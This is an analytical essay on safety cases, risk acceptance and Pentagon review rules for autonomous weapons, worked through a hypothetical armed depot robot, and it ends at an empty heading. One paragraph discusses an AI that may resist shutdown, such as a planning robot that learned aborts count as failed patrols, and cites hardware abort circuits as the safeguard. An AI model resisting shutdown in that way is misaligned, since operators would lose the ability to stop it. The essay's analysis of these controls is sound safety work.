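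UL 4600 also uses safety performance indicators to keep checking the case while the system is in service. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the case. The depot robot could record how quickly it slows whenever the monitor brakes. The case assumes that it loses at least 2.5 m/s of speed every second. If that fell to 2 m/s, the robot would need 8.75 metres to stop instead of 7.5, and the claim about parked vehicles would no longer hold. Because most of these stops happen with nothing dangerous nearby, the engineers could discover the problem before the robot hit anything.

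Indicators are less useful for rare events. A classifier that mislabels one repairman in 1,000 would do so at the depot about once in 50 years. The team would have to measure something more frequent, such as the share of "unsure" labels, and show that changes in it predict dangerous errors.

### Evidence that the method works

Whether safety cases reduce accidents is still largely unknown. Habli and colleagues note that, for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they are effective or worth their cost. This is as true of American hazard logs as of British safety arguments, so the lack of proof is not a reason to prefer either.

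Accident statistics could help to judge whether safety cases work, but people disagree about what they show. Wilkinson, in a review of Leveson's paper that the US Chemical Safety Board published, considered her statement about offshore oil and gas unsubstantiated and at odds with published North Sea data. He also thought the paper gave Nimrod too much space. Even a clear fall in North Sea accidents would be hard to credit to safety cases alone, because Britain introduced them offshore after the Piper Alpha platform fire of 1988 as part of wide reforms that also changed inspection and equipment.

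*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports interviews with nine practitioners and safety experts. They generally found safety cases useful for communicating about safety, but complained of poor tools and too few experienced people. Nine interviews can reveal problems that the method's critics overlook, but can't show how common those problems are or whether any system became safer.

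*What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examined the first documented attempt to apply safety cases to hospital care, using 143 interviews and 13 completed cases. Writing the cases helped staff find hazards, including some that had previously gone unnoticed. It also took scarce time and skill, and staff couldn't fix every problem they found. This is some of the better evidence for the method because it concerns hazards found, not only opinions about usefulness. But the study had no comparison group that spent the same number of hours on a different kind of analysis, and findings from hospital care may not apply to armed robots.

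The evidence for SACE is even more limited. In the 2026 edition, four years after the first, Hawkins and colleagues still described case studies and experiments as future work.

None of these studies measured how often reviewers find a flaw in a safety case. A programme could test its own reviewers by planting known errors in a copy of the case. But if a reviewer found six of ten, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so the programme would need to plant many more errors or use several reviewers. Two reviewers who each find 60% of errors independently would together find 84%, but a second reviewer who misses the same errors as the first adds nothing.

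## What must the safety case for an armed robot show?

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, offers general wording for the overall claim of a safety case: within its defined scope, the system will "achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks". For most machines, the intended outcomes are easy to tell apart from the risks, but for the depot robot the two overlap, because one intended outcome is shooting an armed attacker. The engineers therefore have to state whose safety the case covers before they can argue that the robot is safe.

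### Whose safety the case covers

The safety case covers the robot's operators and mechanics, the guards and other friendly troops, and civilians such as repairmen, delivery drivers and people walking past the fence. It must also cover attackers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, because the law of war protects them. It doesn't cover an attacker who is shooting at a guard, because harm to the intended target isn't a mishap.

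Surrender is especially hard to handle because it depends on a person's behaviour, which can change in seconds. An attacker may be a lawful target until he drops his rifle and raises his hands. The depot's classifier has no label for surrender, so it might still label a man "armed intruder" when his hands are up and his rifle is slung across his back. The team would need evidence that the operator can recognise a surrender on the screen and stop the gun in time.

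The official definition of a wrong target could let a programme undercount mistaken killings. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. Suppose an operator kills a repairman he mistook for an attacker. The programme could argue that the operator did intend to shoot that man, and so leave the death out of its count. In its safety case, the programme should judge each shot by who the person was and what he was doing, whatever the operator believed.

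Guards can also die because the robot does not fire. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, not as never engaging targets. The depot's case therefore needs a limit on shooting the wrong person, which a robot with no ammunition would meet, and another on leaving a guard undefended.

The robot's engineers must also decide whether it may sacrifice one person it protects to save others. *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* (Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary warship whose AI seals a burning compartment and removes the oxygen. This kills the engineers inside but saves the ship, and every part works as designed. A claim that the system "protects the crew" would leave it unclear whether those deaths were a mishap. For the depot robot, the engineers must decide whether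 it may fire at an attacker who is grappling with a guard.

### Nine claims

The table divides the depot robot's safety case into nine claims. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, which the consultancy Adelard wrote for Dstl, Britain's defence research laboratory, provides model arguments for parts of such a case, including hazard analysis and a safety monitor around a learned component. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* recommends looking for ways in which a system may be unsafe, so the table pairs each claim with the doubt most likely to defeat it.

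| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Doubt most likely to defeat it | Precepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot guards only this fence, in stated conditions | Written limits, and tests at their edges | Soldiers borrow it to guard a checkpoint | PSP-2 |
| The team has found the important hazards | Functional hazard analysis, fault trees and STPA, reviewed by outsiders | The analysts left someone out of the control diagram | PSP-1, DSP-1 |
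| The gun never fires without a command | Fault tree, interlock tests, wiring inspection | One fault disables both safety features | OSP-4, DSP-4, DSP-10 |
| Shootings of the wrong person stay below a stated rate | Staged encounters with the whole system, including its operators | Operators repeat the classifier's mistakes | OSP-8, DSP-6, DSP-14 |
| A separate monitor keeps the robot within limits on speed, place and time | Proofs of the monitor's logic, braking tests on the worst ground | The monitor shares a faulty sensor with the steering software | PSP-9, DSP-9 |
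| A person can stop the robot in time, or the robot is safe enough without one | Timed faults during ordinary shifts | The operator has stopped paying attention | PSP-5, OSP-9, OSP-10, DSP-8 |
| After a failure, the robot reaches a safe state | Deliberate faults at every part of the route | The robot doesn't detect the failure | DSP-11 |
| An intruder cannot take control | Attacks by hired specialists on the radio, console and software | Someone steals a console that is already logged in | PSP-8, DSP-2 |
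| The other claims stay true in service | Measurements with thresholds, and someone with authority to suspend patrols | Nobody has time to read the measurements | PSP-1, PSP-4, DSP-1 |

A limit on use is more informative than a label such as "autonomous weapon". *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes that there is no universally accepted definition or benchmark for a fully autonomous weapon system. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) discusses an insurgent who removes the crash-avoidance system from a self-driving car and uses the car to ram a military gate. The car's original safety case would not cover that attack. Moving the depot robot to a checkpoint would be a smaller change, but most of the people it met there would be innocent drivers.

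In the notes to PSP-2 in the 2021 guide, the Department of Defense expects a programme to document the environments and scenarios it designed the system for, and to warn operators when they use it elsewhere. A commander who urgently needs a guard at the checkpoint may ignore the warning, so a better design would make the gun unusable outside a mapped strip along the fence.

The hazard list needs to be checked once it is written. The SACE guidance from the University of York has separate activities for identifying hazardous scenarios and validating them. At the depot, someone who works at the fence should do some of that validation. A repairman, for example, would probably ask what happens when he climbs a ladder holding a drill.

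Some systems must act when nobody can reach them, so the safety case can use an alternative to the claim about human authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes military systems that may operate without communications and faster than a commander can intervene. For such a system, the team has to show that limits set in advance achieve what a supervisor would have. This might be possible if the depot's weapon fired only at small drones in airspace that no person could enter, and the team had checked where the bullets would land. It would be much harder if the weapon could fire at people at the fence, since nobody can write down in advance how every innocent visitor will behave.

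*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) says that AI may resist being shut down. The depot's classifier only labels pictures and can't affect its own power supply, so if an intervention fails, an inattentive operator is a more likely cause. Resistance is a more serious concern for a robot that plans its own actions and has learned that an abort counts as a failed patrol. In both cases, an abort circuit outside the software's control is good evidence that the software can't block an abort.

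Claims in a safety case can also conflict. To keep intruders out, the team might make operators log in again whenever the radio link drops. If that takes 12 seconds, a robot moving at 5 m/s can travel 60 metres, possibly into the car park, before anyone can abort its patrol. Reviewers might approve the security claim and the authority claim separately without noticing this conflict, so the engineers have to analyse them together. A separate abort channel that accepts only a stop command would reduce the conflict.

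### Keeping the case true

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a document that runs from the start of development to decommissioning. None of the 36 US precepts is specifically about monitoring a system in service, although the notes to PSP-1 say that managers must commit resources to safety after fielding.

The 2023 directive requires officials to verify, before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, that a monitoring regime can identify changes in the environment, the data and the way people use the system. Tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The second requirement is sensible, but if engineers retrain a classifier overnight, the trials of the old version do not support the new one. Until they have repeated those trials, the safer response is to withdraw the label or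 take the gun off the robot.

Spayne and his co-authors propose making this provisional status official. In their model, an autonomous system first receives interim accreditation for a particular environment. Full accreditation follows extensive use with consistent results, and officials can withdraw it at any time. The model was still hypothetical in 2024, when the team was testing it in interviews with commanding officers, designers and others.

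### If the robot had no gun

If the same tracked robot inspected drums in a radioactive waste store, most of the nine claims would need only small changes. The engineers would still have to limit where it works, look for hazards, keep it within its limits, plan for failures, keep intruders out and monitor it in service. The claim about uncommanded firing would become one about uncommanded movement, because a stray swing of the robot's arm could puncture a drum.

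*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) recommends that the safety case for a nuclear robot limit its safety claims to the autonomous parts, and that designers use proven technology. The depot team could follow this advice for its brakes and interlocks, but it could not confine the whole argument to the classifier, because the most dangerous errors arise when a person acts on the classifier's label.

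The claim about wrong targets has no real counterpart in the waste store, where nobody is a permitted target and every injury is a safety failure. Stopping is also usually the safe choice there. The armed robot has to distinguish people it is allowed to help kill from people it must not harm, and a guard can die if it hesitates.

### The wrong-target claim in full

Suppose an official is willing to accept no more than one wrongful shooting in 10,000 encounters with people who aren't lawful targets. If 50 depots each have one robot, and each robot meets 20 repairmen a year, the fleet will reach 10,000 encounters in ten years. To support the claim, the engineers have to show that:

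- the expected number and kinds of encounters are realistic
- the classifier labels no more than one in 1,000 of these people "armed intruder"
- the operator accepts no more than one in ten of those wrong labels
- shots at real attackers rarely hit anybody else
- the robot detects when conditions differ from those in the tests

Leaving aside stray bullets for the moment, the expected number of wrongful shootings is the number of encounters multiplied by the two error rates:

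10,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1

If the shootings are independent, an expected value of one person shot in the ten years means a 63% chance of at least one shooting and a 26% chance of two or more. The error rates are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

The calculation is correct only if the one-in-ten rate applies to pictures that the classifier has already got wrong. A team could easily measure something else. It might show operators a random sample of unlabelled pictures of unarmed people, find that they take one in ten for attackers, and put that figure into the product. But pictures that are difficult for software are often difficult for people too. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 encounters are hard, perhaps because a man is carrying a long tool at dusk:

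| | Easy encounters | Hard encounters | All encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong labels from the classifier | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Pictures that operators misjudge without seeing a label | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Expected wrongful shootings | 0.05 | 4.95 | 5 |

The classifier still gets one in 1,000 wrong and operators still misjudge one in ten, but the expected number of wrongful shootings has risen from one to five because both checks depend on the light and so fail together. This happens before the operators have seen the classifier's labels.

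In general, let m be the classifier's error rate for a particular kind of encounter and c the operator's. The expected number of wrongful shootings among N encounters is

N × [mean(m) × mean(c) + cov(m, c)]

The covariance, cov(m, c), measures how much the two rates rise and fall together. Here it is 0.0004, four times the product of the averages (0.0001). An engineer who multiplies the averages assumes that the covariance is zero.

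Showing the label to the operator increases the expected number of wrongful shootings. If operators accept nine in ten wrong labels, as in the earlier fault tree, the classifier's ten mistakes lead to an expected nine wrongful shootings, only one fewer than with no operator. To meet the official's limit with that operator, the classifier could mislabel no more than one person in 9,000.

The covariance can also be negative, so designers should look for a check that works best where the classifier works worst. A thermal camera might help at dusk, and the depot's repair register doesn't depend on light. If the register blocked four in five of the remaining wrongful shots, it would reduce the expected number from nine to 1.8. But the repairs that the maintenance office is most likely to register late are emergency repairs after a storm, which also tend to happen in bad light. The team would have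 to check how many of the classifier's mistakes involve people missing from the register.

### Evidence for the wrong-target claim

The most direct test would be to stage encounters with the complete system, including operators on ordinary shifts and a gun that can't fire. By the rule of three, the team would need about 30,000 encounters without a wrongful decision to fire. At five minutes each, they would take 2,500 hours.

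Testing the two steps separately is much quicker. For the classifier, the team needs the same 2,995 error-free encounters as before. It can then show operators some of the classifier's actual mistakes, with the wrong label on the screen. If they reject 29 out of 29, the team can be 95% confident that they accept fewer than one in ten. Multiplying this acceptance rate by the classifier's error rate gives the combined error rate, without assuming that the classifier and the operator fail independently. Because either test result could be misleading, the team's confidence that both limits hold is lower, but still at least 90%.

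Finding the 29 mistakes is hard because a classifier that passes its own test has made none in 2,995 encounters. The team has to search for mistakes in unusually difficult scenes, and these may be easier or harder for an operator to spot than the ones that will occur in service. The team must also show the operator these pictures without warning, among hundreds of ordinary ones.

Deliberate deception needs its own claim in the safety case and its own test. The 2023 directive requires tests and other measures to give sufficient confidence that a weapon works against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures. An attacker might send an innocent person to the fence carrying a length of pipe to see whether the robot reacts, or to provoke a shooting that embarrasses the army.

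The branch must also cover stray bullets, because a burst aimed correctly at an attacker could hit a farmer in the field behind him. The engineers need a map of where bullets can travel, limits on the gun's elevation and a way to detect people beyond the fence. They should add the expected deaths from stray bullets to those from wrong labels, since the official's limit should cover both.

### What level of risk is acceptable?

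The limit of one in 10,000 was invented for this example, and the US precepts contain no number to replace it. The 2023 directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, but sets none itself.

The UK Ministry of Defence also says a safety case should document evidence that all identified risks are tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable". Roughly, engineers must keep reducing a risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. If a repair register would prevent seven of nine expected deaths for the price of a database and a few tablets, the programme couldn't call the risk acceptable without the register, even if nine deaths were below some official limit.

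The people at risk also differ in how much danger they have accepted. Soldiers accept some from their own side's weapons, and a repairman may accept a little if he knows about the robot and has been trained to approach it. Someone walking past the fence has accepted none and may not know the robot is there. It would be reasonable to set a stricter risk limit for passers-by than for guards, and to report each group's risk separately so that a low average doesn't hide a high risk to one group.

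Many people would prefer to ask whether the robot does better than a human guard. The comparison is appealing because the depot will need guarding either way. If human guards shot two innocent people in 10,000 encounters and the robot shot one, banning the robot would probably lead to more deaths.

A fair comparison would set the robot against a guard doing the whole job, rather than a person classifying still pictures, because a guard can call out to a stranger, ask for a pass and listen to the answer. But a guard may also fire early because he fears for his life. The robot can wait, since losing it costs only money, so it is reasonable to expect fewer wrongful shots from it than from a frightened person.

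Measuring the baseline is harder still. If a guard wrongly shoots one person in 100,000 encounters, researchers would need records of several hundred thousand encounters to estimate the rate, and sentries don't usually record uneventful ones. Experiments with actors and blank ammunition could compare guards with the robot more quickly, but the guards would know they were not in danger. No published baseline seems to exist for a task like the depot robot's.

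In the British system for managing military risk, one set of specialists shows that equipment is safe to operate and another trains people to operate it safely, much as a car needs a roadworthiness certificate and its driver needs a licence. Spayne and colleagues combine the two ideas for lethal autonomous weapons in their journal article *Operating itself safely* (2025). In their 2024 paper, they suggest that a deployed system, like a person, can earn trust through repeated satisfactory performance.

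Showing that the robot is safe from its record at the depot would take a long time. Even if it wrongly shot nine people in every 10,000 encounters, it would have a 98% chance of completing its first year, with 20 encounters, without an incident. A fleet of 50 would have about a 41% chance. The comparison with a human guard also fails for a fleet, because a guard's bad decision affects one depot, whereas 50 copies of the same classifier can make the same mistake on the same winter evening.

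### Can anyone make such a case?

Disagreements about autonomous weapons often concern three legal duties. Distinction means directing attacks only at lawful targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution means taking feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, list as a main objection to autonomous weapons that they could not comply with these duties.

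*Burden of proof in the autonomous weapons debate* argues the opposite side, that people who want a ban haven't yet proved their case. It points out that the law of armed conflict already applies to every use of every weapon, including autonomous ones. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful. It doesn't help the depot team, because a developer's safety case has to prove that one particular weapon is safe enough, and someone could reject a general ban and still refuse to approve the robot.

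Engineers can test some of these duties more thoroughly than others. Part of distinction is a recognition task, and the team can count how often the classifier mistakes a wrench for a rifle. Recognising surrender is harder to test because people surrender in many ways, and actors may do it too clearly. Proportionality is harder still because testers would need a correct answer for each scene to score the robot against, and experienced commanders and lawyers might disagree about whether stopping one attacker justified endangering a lorry driver behind him. The military advantage also depends on what else is happening in the battle, which the robot's camera can't show.

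Designers can sometimes avoid the judgement by using a stricter rule. For example, the depot robot could be programmed never to fire if its sensors detect anyone other than the target within 50 metres of the line of fire. Engineers can test that rule, and it would prevent most of the shots that lawyers would argue about. But the robot would sometimes hold fire when a lawful shot could have saved a guard. That may be acceptable at a fence with other defences nearby. In a crowded town, the robot would hardly ever be able to fire, and its commanders would soon want to relax the rule.

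The strongest argument for confining such safety cases to narrow uses is that people can then make the difficult legal judgement in advance, about one place for a short time, and the machine only has to stay within it. Breeze (2023), in evidence to a UK parliamentary inquiry, argued that precaution puts distinction and proportionality into effect, and that autonomous weapons will have difficulty complying with the law without it. At the depot, precaution could include checking the repair register before each patrol and cancelling the authorisation when the situation changes, and engineers can test whether both happen.

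The judgement becomes less reliable the longer the machine operates on it. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), early autonomous weapons were comparatively simple and constrained, while AI makes longer and more open-ended deployments possible. An officer who has just looked at the fence can say with some confidence who will be there for the next 30 minutes, but nobody could say with similar confidence who a robot will encounter while roaming a district for a month.

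A simple machine isn't enough either. Bell (2025), a US Army War College fellow, finds the same problems with human control, discrimination, proportionality and accountability in the history of anti-personnel landmines, unrestricted submarine warfare and "signature" drone strikes. A landmine is about as predictable as a weapon can be, since it explodes when someone steps on it, but its engineers can't control who will walk there in ten years. A safety case for a narrow use therefore has to limit the place and the period as well as the machine's task.

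Spayne and colleagues concluded from their preliminary work that some autonomous systems will never qualify as safe to operate on their own, and that developers should first ask whether a task needs autonomy at all. For the depot, a weapon that fires only at drones in a closed block of airspace could plausibly have a convincing safety case. The methods described so far cannot support a case for a robot that decides for itself to shoot people at the fence, because no one has shown how to test its judgement of surrender or proportionality. If an operator makes the final decision, the case depends heavily on how many of the classifier's mistakes the operator catches. If the operator catches one in ten, the depot would do better to remove the classifier's label from the screen or disarm the robot.

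## Who approves an autonomous weapon and accepts the remaining risk?

Even a good safety case for the depot robot would leave some risk, and somebody has to sign for it. In the United States, the programme could need four separate decisions:

| Decision | Question | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risk acceptance | Is the remaining risk from each hazard worth taking? | An acquisition official, whose rank depends on the risk |
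| Weapon safety review | Is the evidence about the gun, its circuits and its software good enough? | A board of specialists |
| Legal review | Does the law allow this weapon, and for what uses? | Government lawyers |
| Senior review | Should US forces have a weapon that chooses its targets in this way? | Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials |

A weapon can pass a safety review and fail a legal one, or the reverse. A reliable gun loaded with poisoned bullets might satisfy the safety board, but the law of war bans poison. An ordinary machine gun that sometimes fires by accident in storage is lawful but unsafe.

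### Who signs for the risk

Under MIL-STD-882E, an official must accept a known risk before the programme exposes anyone to it, so the first signature comes before the first live firing test. DoD Instruction 5000.88, which covers the engineering of defence systems, matches the official to the level of risk:

| Risk | Who may accept it |
|---|---|
| High | The service's acquisition executive, its most senior buyer |
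| Serious | The programme executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes |
| Medium or Low | The programme manager |

A representative of the troops who will use the system must also agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk.

This arrangement gives a programme manager a reason to prefer low ratings. If the engineers rate the likelihood of a fatal shot in the shed as "remote", the risk is Serious and goes to the executive officer, but if they rate it as "improbable", the risk is Medium and the manager can accept it. Reviewers should check most carefully the ratings that only just fall within the manager's authority.

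The highest risk-acceptance authority would have to accept the risk of shooting the wrong person. Suppose the robot meets 400 repairmen in 20 years of service and wrongly shoots one person in 10,000, the limit assumed in the safety case. The chance of a wrongful shooting during its life is then about 4%. On the standard's example scale, a probability above one in 1,000 over an item's life is at least "occasional", and an occasional fatal mishap is a High risk.

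Specialists from outside the programme also examine the weapon. The Navy has the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, and the Air Force has the Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board. The Army has its own boards, and a joint process covers weapons that several services share. Reviewers study the hazard analyses, the arming and firing circuits, the explosives and the software evidence. They can object or set conditions, but they don't accept the risk on the programme's behalf.

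Britain gives more of this responsibility to commanders. Since the Nimrod Review, its forces have named "duty holders" at three levels, up to the head of the service, who are personally accountable for an activity's risk to life. They must stop the activity if the risk is no longer both tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 policy on dependable AI, adds senior officers responsible for ensuring that AI is used properly. An American acquisition official can pay for a better interlock but doesn't run the depot, whereas a British duty holder can suspend patrols the same day the robot behaves unsafely, though a commander short of guards may be reluctant to do so.

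### What counts as an autonomous weapon

DoD Directive 3000.09 determines whether a weapon needs the senior review. Under the version reissued in January 2023, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. The 2012 definition, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, said "human operator", but the change makes little difference because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

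The definition does not mention AI. The infrared beam at the depot gate, which is wired to fire a gun, would probably count as an autonomous weapon even though its logic is trivial, while a neural network that only advises a guard would not.

A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. A specific target group is a discrete one, such as a particular formation of tanks. A type of target, such as a model of tank, doesn't qualify. Applied to the depot, these definitions give the following results:

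| Design | Likely category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator judges each person and presses the trigger | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The robot fires at a person after 20 seconds unless the operator cancels | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| The same countdown, used only against a swarm of drones attacking the staffed depot | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| An officer authorises fire in the morning at anyone who cuts the wire | Autonomous | Yes |

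The last row differs from the 2021 precepts guide, under which a weapon with this kind of advance approval could count as semi-autonomous. Under the directive, "anyone who cuts the wire" looks like a class of targets, because the officer has not selected a particular person. A programme that used the guide to classify its weapon could therefore skip a review that the directive requires.

The guide cites, by paragraph number, a 2012 rule that unmanned semi-autonomous weapons may not choose new targets after losing their link. The 2023 text has no direct replacement for that rule. A robot designed to choose its own targets whenever its link failed would have an autonomous mode, so it would generally need senior approval, but its designers must infer this from the definitions.

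Classification also depends on what the designers intend. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. But an operator decides whether it attacks, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. The only differences between such a weapon and an autonomous one may be a rule and a setting. Under the directive, commanders need approval to use a weapon autonomously or modify it to be autonomous, but this protection depends on their knowing what counts as autonomous.

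### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

An autonomous weapon that needs senior review goes through it twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

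Before development, reviewers mainly check the design and the plans. They verify that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", that the weapon will operate only within the intended time and area, and that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. Before fielding, they check what has been demonstrated, for example that operators are trained, that tests were realistic and that operators can understand the display. A working group with members from the test, legal and AI offices, among others, supports both reviews.

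The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend staffed installations, or vehicles with people aboard, from objects such as missiles and drones in very fast or overwhelming attacks
- supervised weapons that defend deployed unmanned vehicles or vessels from objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, on objects

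The exemption for defending unmanned vehicles does not require the attack to be fast or overwhelming. A supervised depot robot whose design had no senior review could therefore shoot at a single slow drone that threatened it. The drone may be a legitimate target, but the bullets could still cause harm where they land.

Acquisition rules are supposed to require a programme to document why it is exempt, before development and again before fielding. The working group gives advice when a service asks for it, but a programme that misclassifies its own weapon might not ask.

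An approved weapon also needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. Moving the depot robot to a busy checkpoint would probably require one. Retraining the classifier on winter coats is a less clear case, because the difference must be "substantial" and the directive gives no measure of that.

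In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who conduct the senior reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive a review. An official who couldn't get the other two reviewers' approval could therefore ask the deputy secretary to waive that requirement. The directive doesn't define urgent need, set an expiry date for a waiver or require a review afterwards. A waiver covers only the senior review, so the rules on testing and the services' duty to conduct legal reviews, which are in other sections, still apply.

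Outsiders can't tell how well any of this works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review process for any particular weapon. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision made the process clearer without adding major new limits. The clearer process helps programme managers, but it doesn't show whether the reviewers have ever rejected anything.

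### Testing and "unanticipated situations"

The directive's testing rules apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, whichever acquisition route a programme takes. They require verification and validation of hardware and software, realistic developmental and operational testing, and "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". A prototype sent to troops for operational use counts as fielded, so the rules would still apply to the depot robot once it was on guard duty, even if the programme called it an experiment.

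After initial operational testing, engineers must check that changes to the weapon haven't degraded critical safety features and identify any new operating states. If a software update let the robot patrol with its gun energised, for example, that state would need its own tests. The Pentagon's operational test office, which now has far fewer staff, helps decide how much retesting is done.

The directive lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the possible causes of failure, which helps safety engineers. Suppose a repairman is carrying a long, thin leak detector that no one included in the training images, and the robot shoots him. Even though every part worked, the Department of Defense would count the shooting as a failure because the system did not perform as intended.

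The directive gives little guidance on unusual situations. A weapon must stop or ask the operator if it can't keep to its limits on time, place and other conditions, but this rule doesn't help if the weapon doesn't detect that the situation is unusual.

### What the lawyers review

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. For an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, lawyers complete a preliminary review before formal development and a full one before fielding. Modifying a weapon can require another review.

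Lawyers need some of the same evidence as safety engineers. If the robot couldn't reliably tell a guard from an attacker, a lawyer might conclude that its users couldn't direct it at lawful targets. But the law sets no maximum error rate, so even if lawyers find that forces can use the weapon lawfully, an official still has to decide whether to accept a risk of, say, one wrongful shooting in 10,000.

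The legal and safety reviews also rest on different assumptions about the people using the weapon. A lawyer can assume that commanders will use it as instructed and be held accountable if they don't. A safety engineer has to design for a tired operator who will sometimes accept the wrong label.

### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, is a wider plan to speed up the use of AI in national security. The order gives little detail about the new text. The update should account for rapidly changing AI, ensure "deliberate adoption" and respect the chain of command. The memorandum also calls for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and for the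 removal of unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

The Pentagon seems to have missed the deadline. RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, relaying a Washington Post report, said no new version had appeared by the end of September. No news report up to 4 December appears to mention its release. An unpublished version may exist, but the January 2023 text is the latest public version.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would write the existing review into law and require systems to let operators intervene and take manual control. The bill would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. At the depot, a near miss might be an operator cancelling a shot at a repairman with two seconds left. Near misses are much more common than deaths,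 so the repository could reveal a dangerous classifier years earlier than a count of shootings.

### What should the new text change?

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes a broader definition in *Defining Autonomy*. The definition would cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands other weapons. The paper argues that the decision to kill increasingly lies in software that combines sensor feeds and assigns targets to many drones, while officials still look for autonomy in the drone itself.

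This would close a plausible gap. If one program chose the targets and sent them to 50 robots that obeyed, each robot might look semi-autonomous to reviewers who examined it alone. But CSIS also wants to cover any military agent whose actions can lead to killing or destruction. That could include a program that only sorts camera feeds, and reviewing such programs would leave senior officials less time for the dangerous cases.

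CSIS also argues for speed, because "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" while Russia learns from combat. The general point is sound, but the evidence is less clear, because CSIS says in the same analysis that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Its proposed remedy, experimenting in exercises on US ranges, fits the current directive fairly well, because exercises and experiments don't count as fielding.

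Just Security recommends tightening the directive's definitions without overhauling it. In its example, a commander sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may hunt each tank separately. The same question arises at the depot if an operator selects three attackers standing together and they run off among the repairmen. A stricter rule, and one much easier to test, would cancel the selection once the group breaks up unless the system has tracked each person continuously.

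NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cites a defence official who said the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's text doesn't support this. It requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it also defines a class of weapons that select and engage targets without further involvement by an operator. The official may have been describing current practice accurately, but practice can change without a change to the directive.

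Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objects to the "compressed" timetable. In a letter covered by DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, after which host countries might withdraw the use of their bases. An enemy would then have a reason to provoke such an accident. This is a useful addition to the usual safety argument, because it means the probability of an accident depends partly on how much an enemy would gain from it. Ninety days may be enough to revise a 24-page document, though, and Gallego could not assess a draft that nobody outside the Pentagon had seen.

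Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, are less worried by the order itself. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the memorandum. He considers an update sensible but says everything depends on what it contains, which is not yet known. Nguyen wants Congress to put the revised rules into law. That would make them harder to weaken quietly, but also slower to correct.

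Critics of autonomous weapons want binding international rules. RTVI reported that US and Russian diplomats had removed several safeguards from a draft UN text in early September, including a requirement that a person check targets selected by AI. The Washington Post's account relied on three unnamed sources, and neither government answered its questions. In Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said that weak rules would mean more civilian casualties and less accountability. The effect on casualties depends on how the weapons compare with the soldiers they replace, which nobody has measured well. Her point about accountability is easier to support, because if no one checked a target, investigators would have to trace responsibility through the people who wrote, tested, approved and switched on the software.

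### Does speed weaken the safety review?

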